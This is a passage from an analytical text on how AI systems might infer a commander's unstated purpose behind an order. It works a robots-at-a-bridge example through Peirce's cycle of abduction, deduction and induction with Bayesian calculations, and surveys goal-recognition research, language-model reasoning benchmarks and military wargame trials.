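Ramírez and Geffner's method can only choose among the hypotheses it is given. Logic-based abduction can combine hypotheses in ways that nobody listed, but it has to build them from assumptions that a programmer allowed. Kautz avoided constructing new plans from the requirements and effects of actions, because a program that can do so has an infinite number to consider. A middle way, proposed in the 1990 work on truth maintenance, is for the program to request new planning information when it needs it and add the result to its candidates.

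Language models can also supply candidate purposes, because their training text describes a vast range of them. *AutoToM* (Zhining Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest what a person might want and believe, and to estimate how probable each suggestion makes the person's actions. It then combines these estimates by the rules of probability. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model generates several hypotheses about what someone is thinking and reweights them as events unfold. Both papers deal with everyday stories and scenes, not military orders.

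A list of candidate purposes can include many bad suggestions without doing much harm, as long as it also includes the true purpose and a later step can sort them. A model asked why a commander might want a watch on a bridge with fuel trucks behind it could easily suggest a refuelling point. It would be less likely to suggest a deliberately unusual purpose, for example one chosen because the commander wants to surprise an enemy who has studied the same doctrine.

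Knowing when to ask for more candidate purposes is harder. AutoToM expands its description of the person's mind when its conclusions are too uncertain. This would not have worked at the bridge, because the robots became more certain when the purpose was missing from their candidates. A better trigger would be a run of observations that none of the current candidates predicted.

New candidate purposes also need sensible priors. A model given observations of the trucks and the nets can generate a purpose that fits every detail, such as practising how to hide fuel trucks near bridges. The observations would have a likelihood close to 1 under this purpose, because the model generated it to match them. Only a low prior can keep it from being ranked first, but the commander's 20 earlier orders give no count on which to base a prior for a purpose nobody had thought of. This is one reason for the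 robots to test a newly proposed purpose against observations they have not yet made.

Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty inferring an enemy's purposes, and have also tried to automate the production of alternative interpretations. DARPA's programme Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) set out to build software that "generates explicit alternative interpretations of events, situations, and trends" from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources, according to a programme summary quoted in Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018). The approach appealed partly because terrorist attacks are too rare to provide much training data. AIDA was meant to interpret events in general rather than orders, but its central idea would suit the robots well. The squad robot's plan recogniser receives only one interpretation, so it cannot detect when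 new evidence starts to favour another that seemed unlikely before, as an analyst with several interpretations can.

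## How would deduction, induction and abduction work together?

A purpose may explain everything the robots have seen only because a program invented it to fit. The robots can test it by working out what else they should see if it is correct, and then looking. Peirce's account of inquiry follows the same order, with abduction proposing an explanation, deduction working out its consequences, and induction checking them against observation.

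### Peirce's cycle of inquiry

"Abduction creates, deduction explicates, and induction verifies" is how Senglaub, Harris and Raybourn (2001), in *Foundations for Reasoning in Cognition-Based Computational Representations of Human Decision Making*, sum up the cycle. Their report comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. The cycle has three steps:

1. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain an observation.
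2. Deduction works out what else should be true if the hypothesis is correct.
3. Induction, in Peirce's later sense, tests those predictions against new observations.

If a prediction fails, the inquirer revises the hypothesis and repeats the steps. The second step, deduction, is easy to overlook, but it provides the definite predictions to test. A camera can't show that the commander wants to protect the bridge for a column, but it can show whether there is a column on the road.

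### The approach road at 17:00

After seeing the fuel trucks, the robots gave P1 (warning) a probability of 0.21, P2 (protecting the bridge) 0.72 and P3 (deception) 0.07. Suppose a column using the bridge would have to be across by 18:00, when the watch ends, and needs an hour to get there along the stretch of road the robots can see. The robots can then deduce that if P2 is true, the column should be on that stretch by 17:00.

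The deduction depends on those added premises. A column could be late or take another road, so the robots put the chance of seeing it under P2 at 0.9 instead of 1. Under P1 the chance is 0.1, because a column might use the road for some other reason. Under P3 the chance is 0.3, because the commander might send real vehicles to make the deception convincing. These estimates already account for the trucks, so the robots don't count the same evidence twice.

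| Purpose | Probability before 17:00 | Chance of seeing the column | Probability if they see it | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (warning) | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| P2 (protecting the bridge) | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| P3 (deception) | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

If the column appears, multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 0.021, 0.648 and 0.021. Dividing by their total of 0.69 gives P2 a probability of 0.94.

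To judge how good a test is, Senglaub and colleagues draw on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. If P2 is false, the robots still have a 15% chance of seeing a column, so this test is fairly severe. If P3 is the only alternative, the chance rises to 30% and the test is less severe.

Mayo would object to the first column of numbers, though, because she distrusts prior probabilities, which can let the investigator's opinions influence the result. The robots' original priors came from counting earlier orders, which partly answers her objection, but somebody still had to estimate the other probabilities.

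### If the column does not come

Suppose the road is empty at 17:00. The robots should first check that they would have seen a column if it had been there, since thick fog could hide one from a camera. If the view is clear, they should update their probabilities to those in the last column of the table. P1 then has a probability of 0.61, and the two purposes that favour staying have 0.39 between them. These probabilities started at 0.6 and 0.4, so the empty road has almost cancelled out the evidence from the trucks.

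The robots should also consider purposes that aren't on their list. P1 leads mostly because P2's prediction failed, and P1 still doesn't explain the trucks. The robots can measure how well each purpose accounts for both observations by multiplying its likelihood for the trucks by its chance of an empty road. This gives 0.09 for P1, 0.07 for P2 and 0.14 for P3. None of these is high, so a purpose they haven't considered may explain the observations better.

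One candidate purpose is to protect the trucks as a refuelling point. Suppose the likelihoods under this purpose are 0.7 for the trucks and 0.95 for the empty road, which multiply to about 0.67. If its prior is 0.05 and the remaining 0.95 is divided among the other three purposes in their old proportions, its posterior is 0.28, compared with 0.44 for P1, 0.17 for P2 and 0.11 for P3.

The robots can test this purpose too. If the trucks are a refuelling point, vehicles should come to them for fuel, and the robots have until 18:00 to watch for any arrivals.

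Each round of the cycle takes time. If the robots wait at the bridge until 17:00 for the result of the first test, nobody is watching the ford, and under P1 the enemy may cross there in the meantime. Senglaub and colleagues likewise argue that a machine's correct reasoning is of little use if it takes too long.

When the radio comes back, the commander can tell the robots what the purpose was. They can then add this watch to the 20 earlier ones, which is induction in the older sense. If the purpose was P2, its prior for the next watch rises from 6/20 (0.30) to 7/21 (0.33).

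### The Sandia model

Senglaub and colleagues proposed building Peirce's cycle into a machine. They wanted it to become part of a combat simulation and support commanders' decisions. Uncertain information would go in, and knowledge or courses of action would come out. The model has four main parts:

- **Abduction** generates hypotheses, partly by analogy. For example, somebody who notices that an atom resembles a solar system might guess that the forces in both follow the same kind of law.
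- **Deduction** connects premises to conclusions.
- **Induction** tests hypotheses against data and feeds the results back into the machine's store of experience.
- **Constraints**, such as rules of engagement, remove some hypotheses early. To imitate a particular decision-maker, the machine could also filter hypotheses by that person's culture, personality, stress and fatigue.

The constraints would cause trouble at the bridge, because the model uses "hypothesis" both for an explanation of events and for a possible solution to a problem. A rule against firing first should remove some of the robots' own options, but not the hypothesis that the enemy is about to fire.

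Senglaub and colleagues also use "deduction" loosely. They count pattern recognition as deduction, although a program can misidentify a vehicle from an accurate picture. For counter-terrorism, they suggest that a machine should generate hypotheses, a person should act as the "deductive component" by selecting a probable one, and the two should test it together. That selection is closer to inference to the best explanation than to deduction. They wanted a machine to do the abduction because people tend to assume that an adversary thinks as they do, whereas a machine may lack cultural biases. That argument is weaker for today's language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

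Nobody had built the whole model when the report appeared. The one test the report describes used Echo, a simulation in which simple agents compete for resources and reproduce. The researchers gave some agents two methods for finding causes described by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method of agreement looks for the one circumstance that every case of an effect has in common. The method of difference looks for the one circumstance that differs between a case where the effect occurs and a case where it doesn't. These agents tried out encounters with a sample of the others and used the methods to work out which features went with success.

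The modified agents consistently outperformed the unmodified ones, but the report gives no figures. Even a large advantage would show only that learning from a sample helped, because the test did not include the full cycle or anything like inferring a commander's purpose.

### Reading an order together with the commander's actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, did build and test a working combination, though they describe it in terms of probability and not of Peirce's cycle. Their program, CLIPS, helps a person whose instructions are ambiguous. For example, a player in a computer game asks for "the red key" when there are three. A human helper would look at where the player was heading, and CLIPS does much the same:

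1. It starts with a list of possible goals, all equally likely.
2. For each goal, a planner works out how the person and the assistant could best achieve it together.
3. CLIPS estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each plan. As in Ramírez and Geffner's method, cheaper actions are more likely.
4. It assumes that the person has mentioned a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how likely someone would be to describe those steps in the words the person used.
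5. It combines these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

In Peirce's terms, the planning serves as deduction, and the comparison with words and actions serves as induction. Abduction is the weakest part, because people wrote the list of goals in advance.

One advantage of CLIPS over the fuel-truck calculation is that nobody has to choose a single value for b, the strength of the preference for efficient plans. CLIPS uses the person's actions to infer which of 33 possible values fit.

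CLIPS also counts only the person's actions as evidence, which avoids a mistake the robots could easily make. An assistant that counted its own actions too might notice that it hadn't moved and infer that the person didn't need it to. Similarly, the robots shouldn't treat the hours they have spent at the bridge as evidence that the commander wants them there.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game where a player wants one of four gems, most behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated household with six to 12 possible goals. They also asked 100 people to judge problems from the game.

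| Who or what inferred the goal | Average probability given to the true goal: game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same program, using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same program, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that can read pictures | 0.29 | Not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so the player's actions were almost useless by themselves. But when CLIPS combined them with the player's words, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.74. This is encouraging for the robots at the bridge, which also have an ambiguous instruction and a few of the speaker's actions to work from.

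CLIPS was also good at choosing how to help. In the game, 97% of the keys and doors it chose were right, and it found 97% of the right ones. Programs that took the instruction literally found only about half of them. In one problem, the player asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. In military terms, the second key was an implied task.

However, the tests were much easier than the bridge case, because the assistant could see the whole game board and the true goal was always on a short list. The researchers also decided by hand which kinds of action a speaker would mention. CLIPS checks every goal and plan in turn, which would take too long if there were many, and it cannot ask questions. It also assumes that everything the person does is part of a plan shared with the assistant, whereas a commander pursuing P3 also parks trucks for the enemy to see.

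### Adding goals to the list

Later systems have replaced the fixed list with language models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes one that observes a person choosing between restaurants, some of which may be closed. A language model generates possible preferences and the actions that would follow from each, and inverse planning is then used to infer what the person prefers.

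BALI is a system for robots that help people cook. Its language model adds goals when new actions or remarks suggest them and removes goals that no longer have support. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested BALI in simulated kitchens and in a small real-world demonstration. They report in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* that it made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with. Removing goals could be risky at the bridge, because a purpose that looks unsupported at 15:00 may be the best explanation at 17:00.

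BALI also measures its uncertainty about the goal, using entropy, and asks a question when that uncertainty outweighs the disruption of interrupting. On an entropy scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all three purposes equally likely), the robots' uncertainty after seeing the trucks is 0.68. It falls to 0.24 if the column appears and rises to 0.85 if it doesn't. With a working radio, a robot that asked whenever its uncertainty passed 0.8 would therefore call headquarters about the missing column.

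BALI picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Without a radio, the robots could use the same calculation to decide what to look at. Before 17:00, they have a 69% chance of seeing the column, so looking at the approach road should reduce their uncertainty from 0.68 to about 0.43 on average. They could compare this with the reduction they expect from testing other predictions, such as whether engineers will come to inspect the bridge.

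### What the machine must know about its surroundings

The deductive step needs a model of how the world responds to events and actions. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) describes this model as a branching tree in which the machine's possible actions alternate with things it cannot control, such as the weather or an enemy's moves. If the robots had three possible actions and the surroundings could respond to each in four ways, every round would multiply the number of branches by 12. After five rounds there would be 248,832 branches, so a machine can usually look only a few steps ahead.

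The tree is only as good as the knowledge it is based on. A robot that didn't know how fast a column moves could not have worked out when to look for one. Sifakis considers entirely new situations the hardest, because the machine must recognise a gap in its knowledge and then fill it. The robots face this difficulty when the column doesn't come. He also warns that a model of the world can predict what might happen but cannot determine what the machine should do.

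Errors can also accumulate. Sifakis notes that language models translate questions into database queries correctly less than 90% of the time. Even at 90%, a task that needs ten correct translations would succeed only about 35% of the time if the errors are independent and nothing catches them. Peirce's cycle could catch some of them, because a mistake in an early step may lead to a prediction that fails.

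Sifakis's design for an autonomous machine is theoretical, so it is better evidence of what such a machine needs than of whether the design would work.

### Three ways to build it

Engineers could put the parts together in at least three ways.

| Design | Where errors enter | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic reasoner with learned parts | The learned parts misread the scene or the order, or the rules are wrong or incomplete. | The facts, rules and steps of reasoning, but not how the learned parts arrived at the facts |
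| A probabilistic model with a language model in front | The language model omits a purpose or misreads the order, or the probabilities are poor. | The list of purposes, the numbers and the arithmetic, but not how the language model arrived at its suggestions |
| A single language model reasoning in text | Any step: reading the scene, listing purposes, making predictions or weighing the evidence | The written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer |

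The robot built to accompany an army squad was mostly a **symbolic reasoner**. If a camera program mistook farm lorries for military vehicles, such a machine would reason correctly from a false report. A person reading its records could find the false report but might not learn why the camera program made it.

Sifakis favours combining learned and symbolic parts, but says that nobody has found a satisfactory way to connect them. A machine can search its stored knowledge by general similarity, which is fast but gives no reason for selecting a particular fact. It can also follow explicit links between facts, which people can check, but this requires a precise question, so the machine must already have identified what is relevant. For example, a robot that searched for "bridge" might never find a note about the depth of the ford.

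**Probabilistic model.** This design, which CLIPS exemplifies, suits the bridge best because it tracks several possible purposes at once and shows how much each piece of evidence changed their probabilities. An officer could look at the table for 17:00 and object that a column in this army is late more often than one time in ten. The officer would find it harder to notice a purpose that the language model had never suggested. The numbers may also look more reliable than they are, especially if a language model supplied them.

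A **single language model** is the easiest design to set up and can draw on the widest knowledge, but its explanations can be convincing even when they are wrong. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a block-stacking problem in which a model argued plausibly for the wrong goal. In the tests of CLIPS, GPT-4V often misread the picture and then reasoned sensibly from the wrong positions of keys and doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such a model might do much better with an accurate written description of the scene. They used a preview version from November 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

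Sifakis objects that plans made by reasoning in text are fixed sequences of actions. Even a method that explores several lines of reasoning gets no feedback from the world while it is planning. This is a fair criticism of a model that writes one plan and carries it out. It applies less to a model that checks the situation after each action and revises its plan, although revising doesn't guarantee safe actions.

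A person can check the model's predictions without relying on its written reasoning. At 16:00, the model could record how likely a column is to be on the approach road by 17:00 under each purpose. If it couldn't change those numbers later, it couldn't explain away an empty road by reinterpreting P2 as never having required a column to arrive on time.

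## How well do current AI systems infer intent in tests?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which a commander records the purpose of an order but withholds it from an AI system, which must infer it from the situation. *Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI* (2022) called research on how well even human subordinates' behaviour reflects a superior's intent "quite sparse". The nearest evidence on machines comes from games, logic puzzles, stories about what people believe and military planning exercises. Many of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their results are better evidence of what was difficult at the time than of what the newest systems can do.

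### Inferring a player's strategy

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, which they wrote with commander's intent in mind. They used Risk, a board game in which players fight over territory. Each of 230 players saw where two opponents had put their troops and then placed 14 of their own. The player rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, on a scale from -100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent. The player then described the strategy in their own words. This produced more than 1,000 descriptions, each with a record of the player's goals and constraints.

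The researchers divided each goal's scale into five equal ranges, so inferring a goal meant using the description and the troop positions to pick the right range. They held back 30 examples and used them to compare a small language model trained on the rest, 114 people recruited online, and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5.

| Interpreter | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
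| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

Picking ranges at random would get 1.2 goals right on average, so people did only a little better than chance. They may have understood the strategies better than their scores suggest. Tambwekar and colleagues point out that players used the scale differently, so one player's 40 could mean the same as another's 80. The trained model had learned how players tended to use the scale from hundreds of other examples, whereas each person saw one worked example. The model's lead shows how much induction helps when there are many records of the same task, but a robot serving a new commander wouldn't have those records.

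The players also stated their intent, however vaguely, just after filling in a form about it, so they may have reused the form's wording. Nothing on the board changed afterwards. The test therefore measured how well an interpreter turns a stated intent into goals and constraints. The tool that Dutch platoon commanders tried performs the same task, but the robots at the bridge have no stated intent to work from.

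### Is abduction the weakest of the three?

Abduction is the kind of reasoning the robots depend on most, and language models often do it worse than deduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models, including versions of GPT and Llama, on syllogisms, which are short arguments like Peirce's about the beans. The models generally did worse on the abductive problems than on the deductive ones. A survey, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), paired results on abductive and deductive tests from the same model used in the same way. In most pairs, the model scored below 50% on abduction but did well on deduction.

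The abductive tests in the survey's comparison may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that abduction itself is the problem. A deductive question usually has one right answer, but several explanations may fit the same observation, and the marking scheme may accept only one. The survey recommends more experiments that test all three kinds of reasoning under comparable conditions.

Training may also favour deduction. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding answers that a program can check. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) notes that such a reward is hard to define when a problem has many acceptable hypotheses.

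Their own test, which they later extended to newer models, gives a more detailed picture. It uses invented kinds of creature, such as the "wumpus", so a model can't rely on facts it has read. Each problem describes a small world with some facts missing, along with a few observations, and the model has to propose the missing facts. With familiar animals in place of the invented ones, the three kinds of problem look like this:

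- **Induction:** Sally, Polly and Amy are cats, and all three are cute. The missing fact is that all cats are cute.
- **Abduction:** Amy has several properties that all cats have. The missing fact is that Amy is a cat.
- **Both:** several rats turn out to be mammals. The missing fact is that all rats are mammals.

The kinds of creature form a hierarchy, and the problems get harder as the hierarchy gets taller. Sun and Saparov scored seven models on two main measures. Weak accuracy is how often a model's hypotheses explain all the observations, and strong accuracy is how often they match the simplest set of hypotheses that explains them all.

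With one missing fact and the shortest hierarchy, every model scored above 80% on both measures. In taller hierarchies, the abductive problems were the easiest of the three types. In the tallest, Gemma 3 27B still scored nearly 50% on weak accuracy for abductive problems, against about 10% for mixed ones. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can often find a suitable kind for Amy by looking for one with the right property, without understanding the hierarchy. Abduction is therefore not always the weakest of the three forms of reasoning, though the test left out deduction, so the two can't be compared here.

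Scores fell sharply when several facts were missing at once. In the main comparison, adding a second level to the hierarchy cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The newer reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3 70B. In smaller worlds, they nearly always found hypotheses that explained the observations, but they found the simplest set less often. As the worlds grew, their success at finding the simplest set also dropped faster than their success at finding any explanation.

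A third measure, called quality, is the average number of times each proposed hypothesis helps to explain an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest set of hypotheses. Suppose the robots at the bridge have seen fuel trucks and engineers marking the road, and have noticed that the watch ends at 18:00. One hypothesis, that a column will cross before 18:00, explains all three observations, so its average is 3. A model with this weakness might instead propose that the trucks have stopped to rest, the engineers are practising and another unit takes over at 18:00. Together these hypotheses account for every observation, but they miss the purpose that connects them. Each explains only one observation, so the average is 1 and the quality is 1/3.

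The researchers designed these puzzles so that the simplest explanation is right, but the simplest explanation of a commander's actions may be wrong. Under P3 (deception), the simple explanation is false, and a model that had learned to choose simple explanations might choose it.

Sun and Saparov also found models offering an observation as its own explanation. Training on similar puzzles raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11% in the simplest worlds but only 1.5% in the most complex. Nobody seems to have tested successive generations of models on comparable deduction, induction and abduction problems, which would be necessary to find out whether the gap between abduction and deduction is closing.

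### Reading other minds

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what other people believe, want and intend. In a typical test, the test-taker reads a short story in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows, and then says what that character believes. For example, the bridge commander gave the order when the river was high and hasn't heard that it has fallen, so they still believe that nobody can use the ford. A model can work out that belief without knowing the purpose of the order. Predicting what the commander would order after hearing about the ford is harder, because the answer depends on the purpose.

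*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 already had mixed results on such tests. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints, but not at recognising social blunders. In a study of how people and robots interact, small changes to the context made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much less accurate, which suggests that they were relying on superficial patterns. But people also fail some altered stories, so failing one doesn't prove that a model has no understanding. In another study, where people and models worked together in real time, theory-of-mind abilities improved understanding but not the team's performance.

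One possible reason is that working out what somebody thinks and using that knowledge are separate steps. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested the two steps separately and found a gap between them in the language models of the time. A robot with this gap might correctly report that the commander probably wants warning of a crossing, but still plan to stay at the bridge. Asking a machine to name the purpose therefore does not show that it will act on it.

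Another way to test understanding is to change the wording of a request and see whether the response changes. A model that understood people well would give the same answer to "watch the bridge until 18:00" and "keep an eye on the bridge till six". *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses requests that express several intents, each in several wordings, to measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the intent and how much from the wording. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually responded more to intent, but the improvement was uneven and often modest. The bridge order poses the opposite problem, because P1 (warning), P2 (protecting the bridge) and P3 all produce the same wording.

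Researchers at the University of British Columbia built a benchmark called IntentGrasp from 49 existing datasets. The most recent models in this group of tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all scored below 60% on 12,909 test cases, according to NeuronFeed's *IntentGrasp Benchmark Reveals Major Intent Understanding Gaps*. This is a news summary, so it is weaker evidence than the study itself, and newer models have since appeared. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same cases. If people often disagree about what a speaker meant, even a perfect reader of intentions would sometimes be marked wrong.

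### Instructions with something missing

A subordinate with an incomplete order has to notice what is missing and then ask or guess. Saad and colleagues tested guessing with the same kind of game used to test CLIPS, in which a helper fetches keys for a player. In one problem, the player asks for the red key, but a yellow door also blocks the way, so a good helper brings the yellow key too.

The test had 20 problems, eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. A computer simulated the player, and 52 students each attempted ten problems as the helper. Three language models attempted all 20, once with each of two prompts. The plain prompt gave them nearly the same information as the students received, including two worked problems. The detailed prompt gave them additional rules and seven worked examples of the reasoning. One rule was to infer the gem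 from the player's movements.

| Helper | Inferred the right goal | Put the plan's steps in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, detailed prompt | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, plain prompt | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, detailed prompt | 30% | 30% |

Every model did worse than the students with the plain prompt, which allows the fairer comparison. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 problems out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o was better than the students. All three models now have more capable successors, which might not need such a detailed prompt.

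The detailed prompt worked because somebody already knew what sort of inference the problems required. Similarly, Sun and Saparov found that eight worked examples as difficult as the test problem helped models with the harder puzzles, but eight easy examples made no significant difference. Anyone able to prepare such examples for the bridge would already have thought of the ford, and could have put it in the order.

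Saad and colleagues also asked the models to label each instruction as clear or unclear, a simple test of whether they notice that something is missing. But the helper was expected to respond with a plan rather than a question, and the detailed prompt told the models to be helpful even when the instruction was unclear. This suits robots that have lost radio contact, but it doesn't show whether a machine with a working radio would call headquarters or act on a guess. A machine that always guesses could score well on this test and still be a dangerous subordinate.

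A complete instruction can also cause trouble if carrying it out would damage something else the commander cares about. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested ten commands on four small language models that controlled a group of agents guarding several gates. Given a request about the east gate, some models sent several agents there and left other gates unguarded. This was a failure under strict marking because it broke a coverage rule. A more lenient scheme could accept it if the agents still monitored the site well enough overall.

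The smallest model, Gemma 2B, succeeded every time under both schemes, and the larger Qwen 2.5 7B did worst. Ten commands are too few to say much about which model is better. The models' instructions also included the coverage rule, so the experiment tested whether they could obey a stated rule while carrying out a request. The robots at the bridge have no rule about covering the ford and would have to infer that it mattered.

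### Military trials

The US Army War College has tried language models in several exercises. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an experiment there with staff officers from a theatre army, the headquarters for army forces across a region. In the experiment, the models could not calculate reliably, had no real grasp of geography, and did not reliably remember anything beyond the text they could take in at once. Each weakness would be a handicap at the bridge, where the robots have to work out how long a column takes to arrive, which crossings they can see, and what headquarters knew about the river when it wrote the order.

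In July 2025, a team of officers in a War College wargame used Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players discovered the mistake half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the plan because "the machine said it was okay". This is evidence about people's trust in machines as much as about Donovan, and the same trust might make it hard to correct a subordinate robot that misread its commander's intent.

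In another exercise that month, students drew up American policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan brought it up. The instructor, who noticed the gap after watching earlier classes respond to the same exercise, thought they should have considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf regard Donovan's omission as a failure of abduction, but the students made the same omission, so the exercise doesn't show that people were better at this kind of reasoning. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", and it concerns one model that is now outdated.

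Newer models did much better at the same college. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe how three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. All four passed without being given the core course materials, and one did significantly better than the others. Because examiners can follow up on an answer, a model can't pass just by recalling a standard response. But the examination measures strategic thinking in general, so an officer could pass it easily and still misread a brief order from a commander they had never met.

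Other trials have mostly looked at how much work a staff can do. According to an account in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI helped novice planners at the US Army Command and General Staff College do more work and apply doctrine more thoroughly in a November 2025 wargame. An officer told Breaking Defense that his brigade could use AI to send a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving its own orders. Sending orders sooner gives subordinates more time to prepare, but neither result shows whether the plans served the higher commander's purpose.

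Planning systems usually receive the purpose as an input. In COA-GPT, which uses a language model to propose courses of action, staff specify the objectives and constraints and then adjust the proposals. This is a sensible way to plan while staff are available. It tests whether the system can follow an intent that people keep explaining to it, but the robots lost that help when they lost radio contact.

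*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found that the proprietary ones consistently outperformed those that anyone can download. It compared their decisions in general, not how well they infer intent, but the result matters for robots that lose contact. A robot that is cut off cannot use a model on a distant server, so it may have to rely on a weaker one that it can carry.

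Plain-language command of machines is already in use outside the laboratory. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an Australian Army paper, reports that soldiers in Ukraine have used a mobile app with a language-model interface from Palantir. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that companies and armed forces are building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine battlefield data. It gives the hypothetical example of a commander who tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent has to reason from scattered evidence, but the commander has already told it the purpose of the search.

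Companies also demonstrate such systems themselves. Scout AI, for example, has demonstrated Fury, which takes orders for drones in plain language. A seller's demonstration shows at most that the system can carry out an order the company chose. Independent trials are needed to measure how often it would understand other people's orders, and there are few of those. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* acknowledges that AI wargaming has so far produced "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence". Scale AI sells this kind of software and would benefit from more experiments, but the admission does not make its own products look good.

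### A test that would settle more

In most of these tests, the researchers choose one right answer and the speaker wants the machine to understand. A real commander may accept any of several actions, pursue two purposes at once, or disguise the purpose from an enemy who is also watching. The Risk players are a partial exception because they recorded their own goals, but they then described those goals to the interpreter.

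The experiment with American company commanders is a better model for a direct test, because the battalion commanders stated their expectations first. A version for machines could work like this:

1. Serving officers write new orders in their usual way. Each officer also records the purpose, the outcomes to avoid, and a ranking of possible actions for several surprises.
2. Researchers remove the purpose from the order and prepare several versions of the situation, which differ only in the evidence about that purpose.
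3. Human subordinates and machines receive the same order, background information and surprise. They say in their own words what they would do and how probable they consider each purpose they can think of.
4. The officer who wrote the order judges the actions without knowing who or what proposed them.

The orders have to be new so that they don't appear in any model's training text. The different versions in the second step guard against lucky answers. If three versions of the bridge situation point to P1, P2 and P3 in turn, a robot that never leaves the bridge gets two out of three right. If a robot must get all three right to score, that robot scores nothing, and one that tosses a coin each time succeeds on average once in eight attempts.

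Rankings would give credit for near misses. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, had people rank courses of action in a simulated law-enforcement task, and used the correlation between rankings to measure how they interpreted the intent. If two people rank n actions and d is the difference between the two ranks an action receives, the usual formula for the correlation is

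1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and -1 when one reverses the other. Suppose a commander with P1 in mind ranks going to the ford first, then watching it from a nearby hill, staying at the bridge, and leaving the river altogether. A robot that only swaps the first two has a correlation of 0.8 with the commander. A robot that moves staying to first place and keeps the other three in order has a correlation of 0.4. Subordinates should rank the actions only after answering in their own words, because seeing the list first would suggest what to consider.

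The probabilities should be scored as well, because a wrong answer is more dangerous when the machine is certain of it. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, does this. It takes the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the real purpose, 0 for the others), squares these differences and adds them up. A lower score is better. After seeing the fuel trucks, the robots gave P1, P2 and P3 probabilities of 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07. These would score 0.13 if the real purpose was P2, but 1.15 if it was P1. Equal probabilities, which would mean the robots had no idea which purpose was real, would score 0.67 in either case, so they would have been the better answer if the purpose was P1.

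A useful test would also need to be much larger than the American one, which had 32 responses. If people matched their commander's intent 34% of the time, as the company commanders did, and a machine did so 50% of the time, researchers would need about 150 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten subordinates' responses to the same order would not be independent, because they would all have the same clues, so the test would need many orders from many officers.

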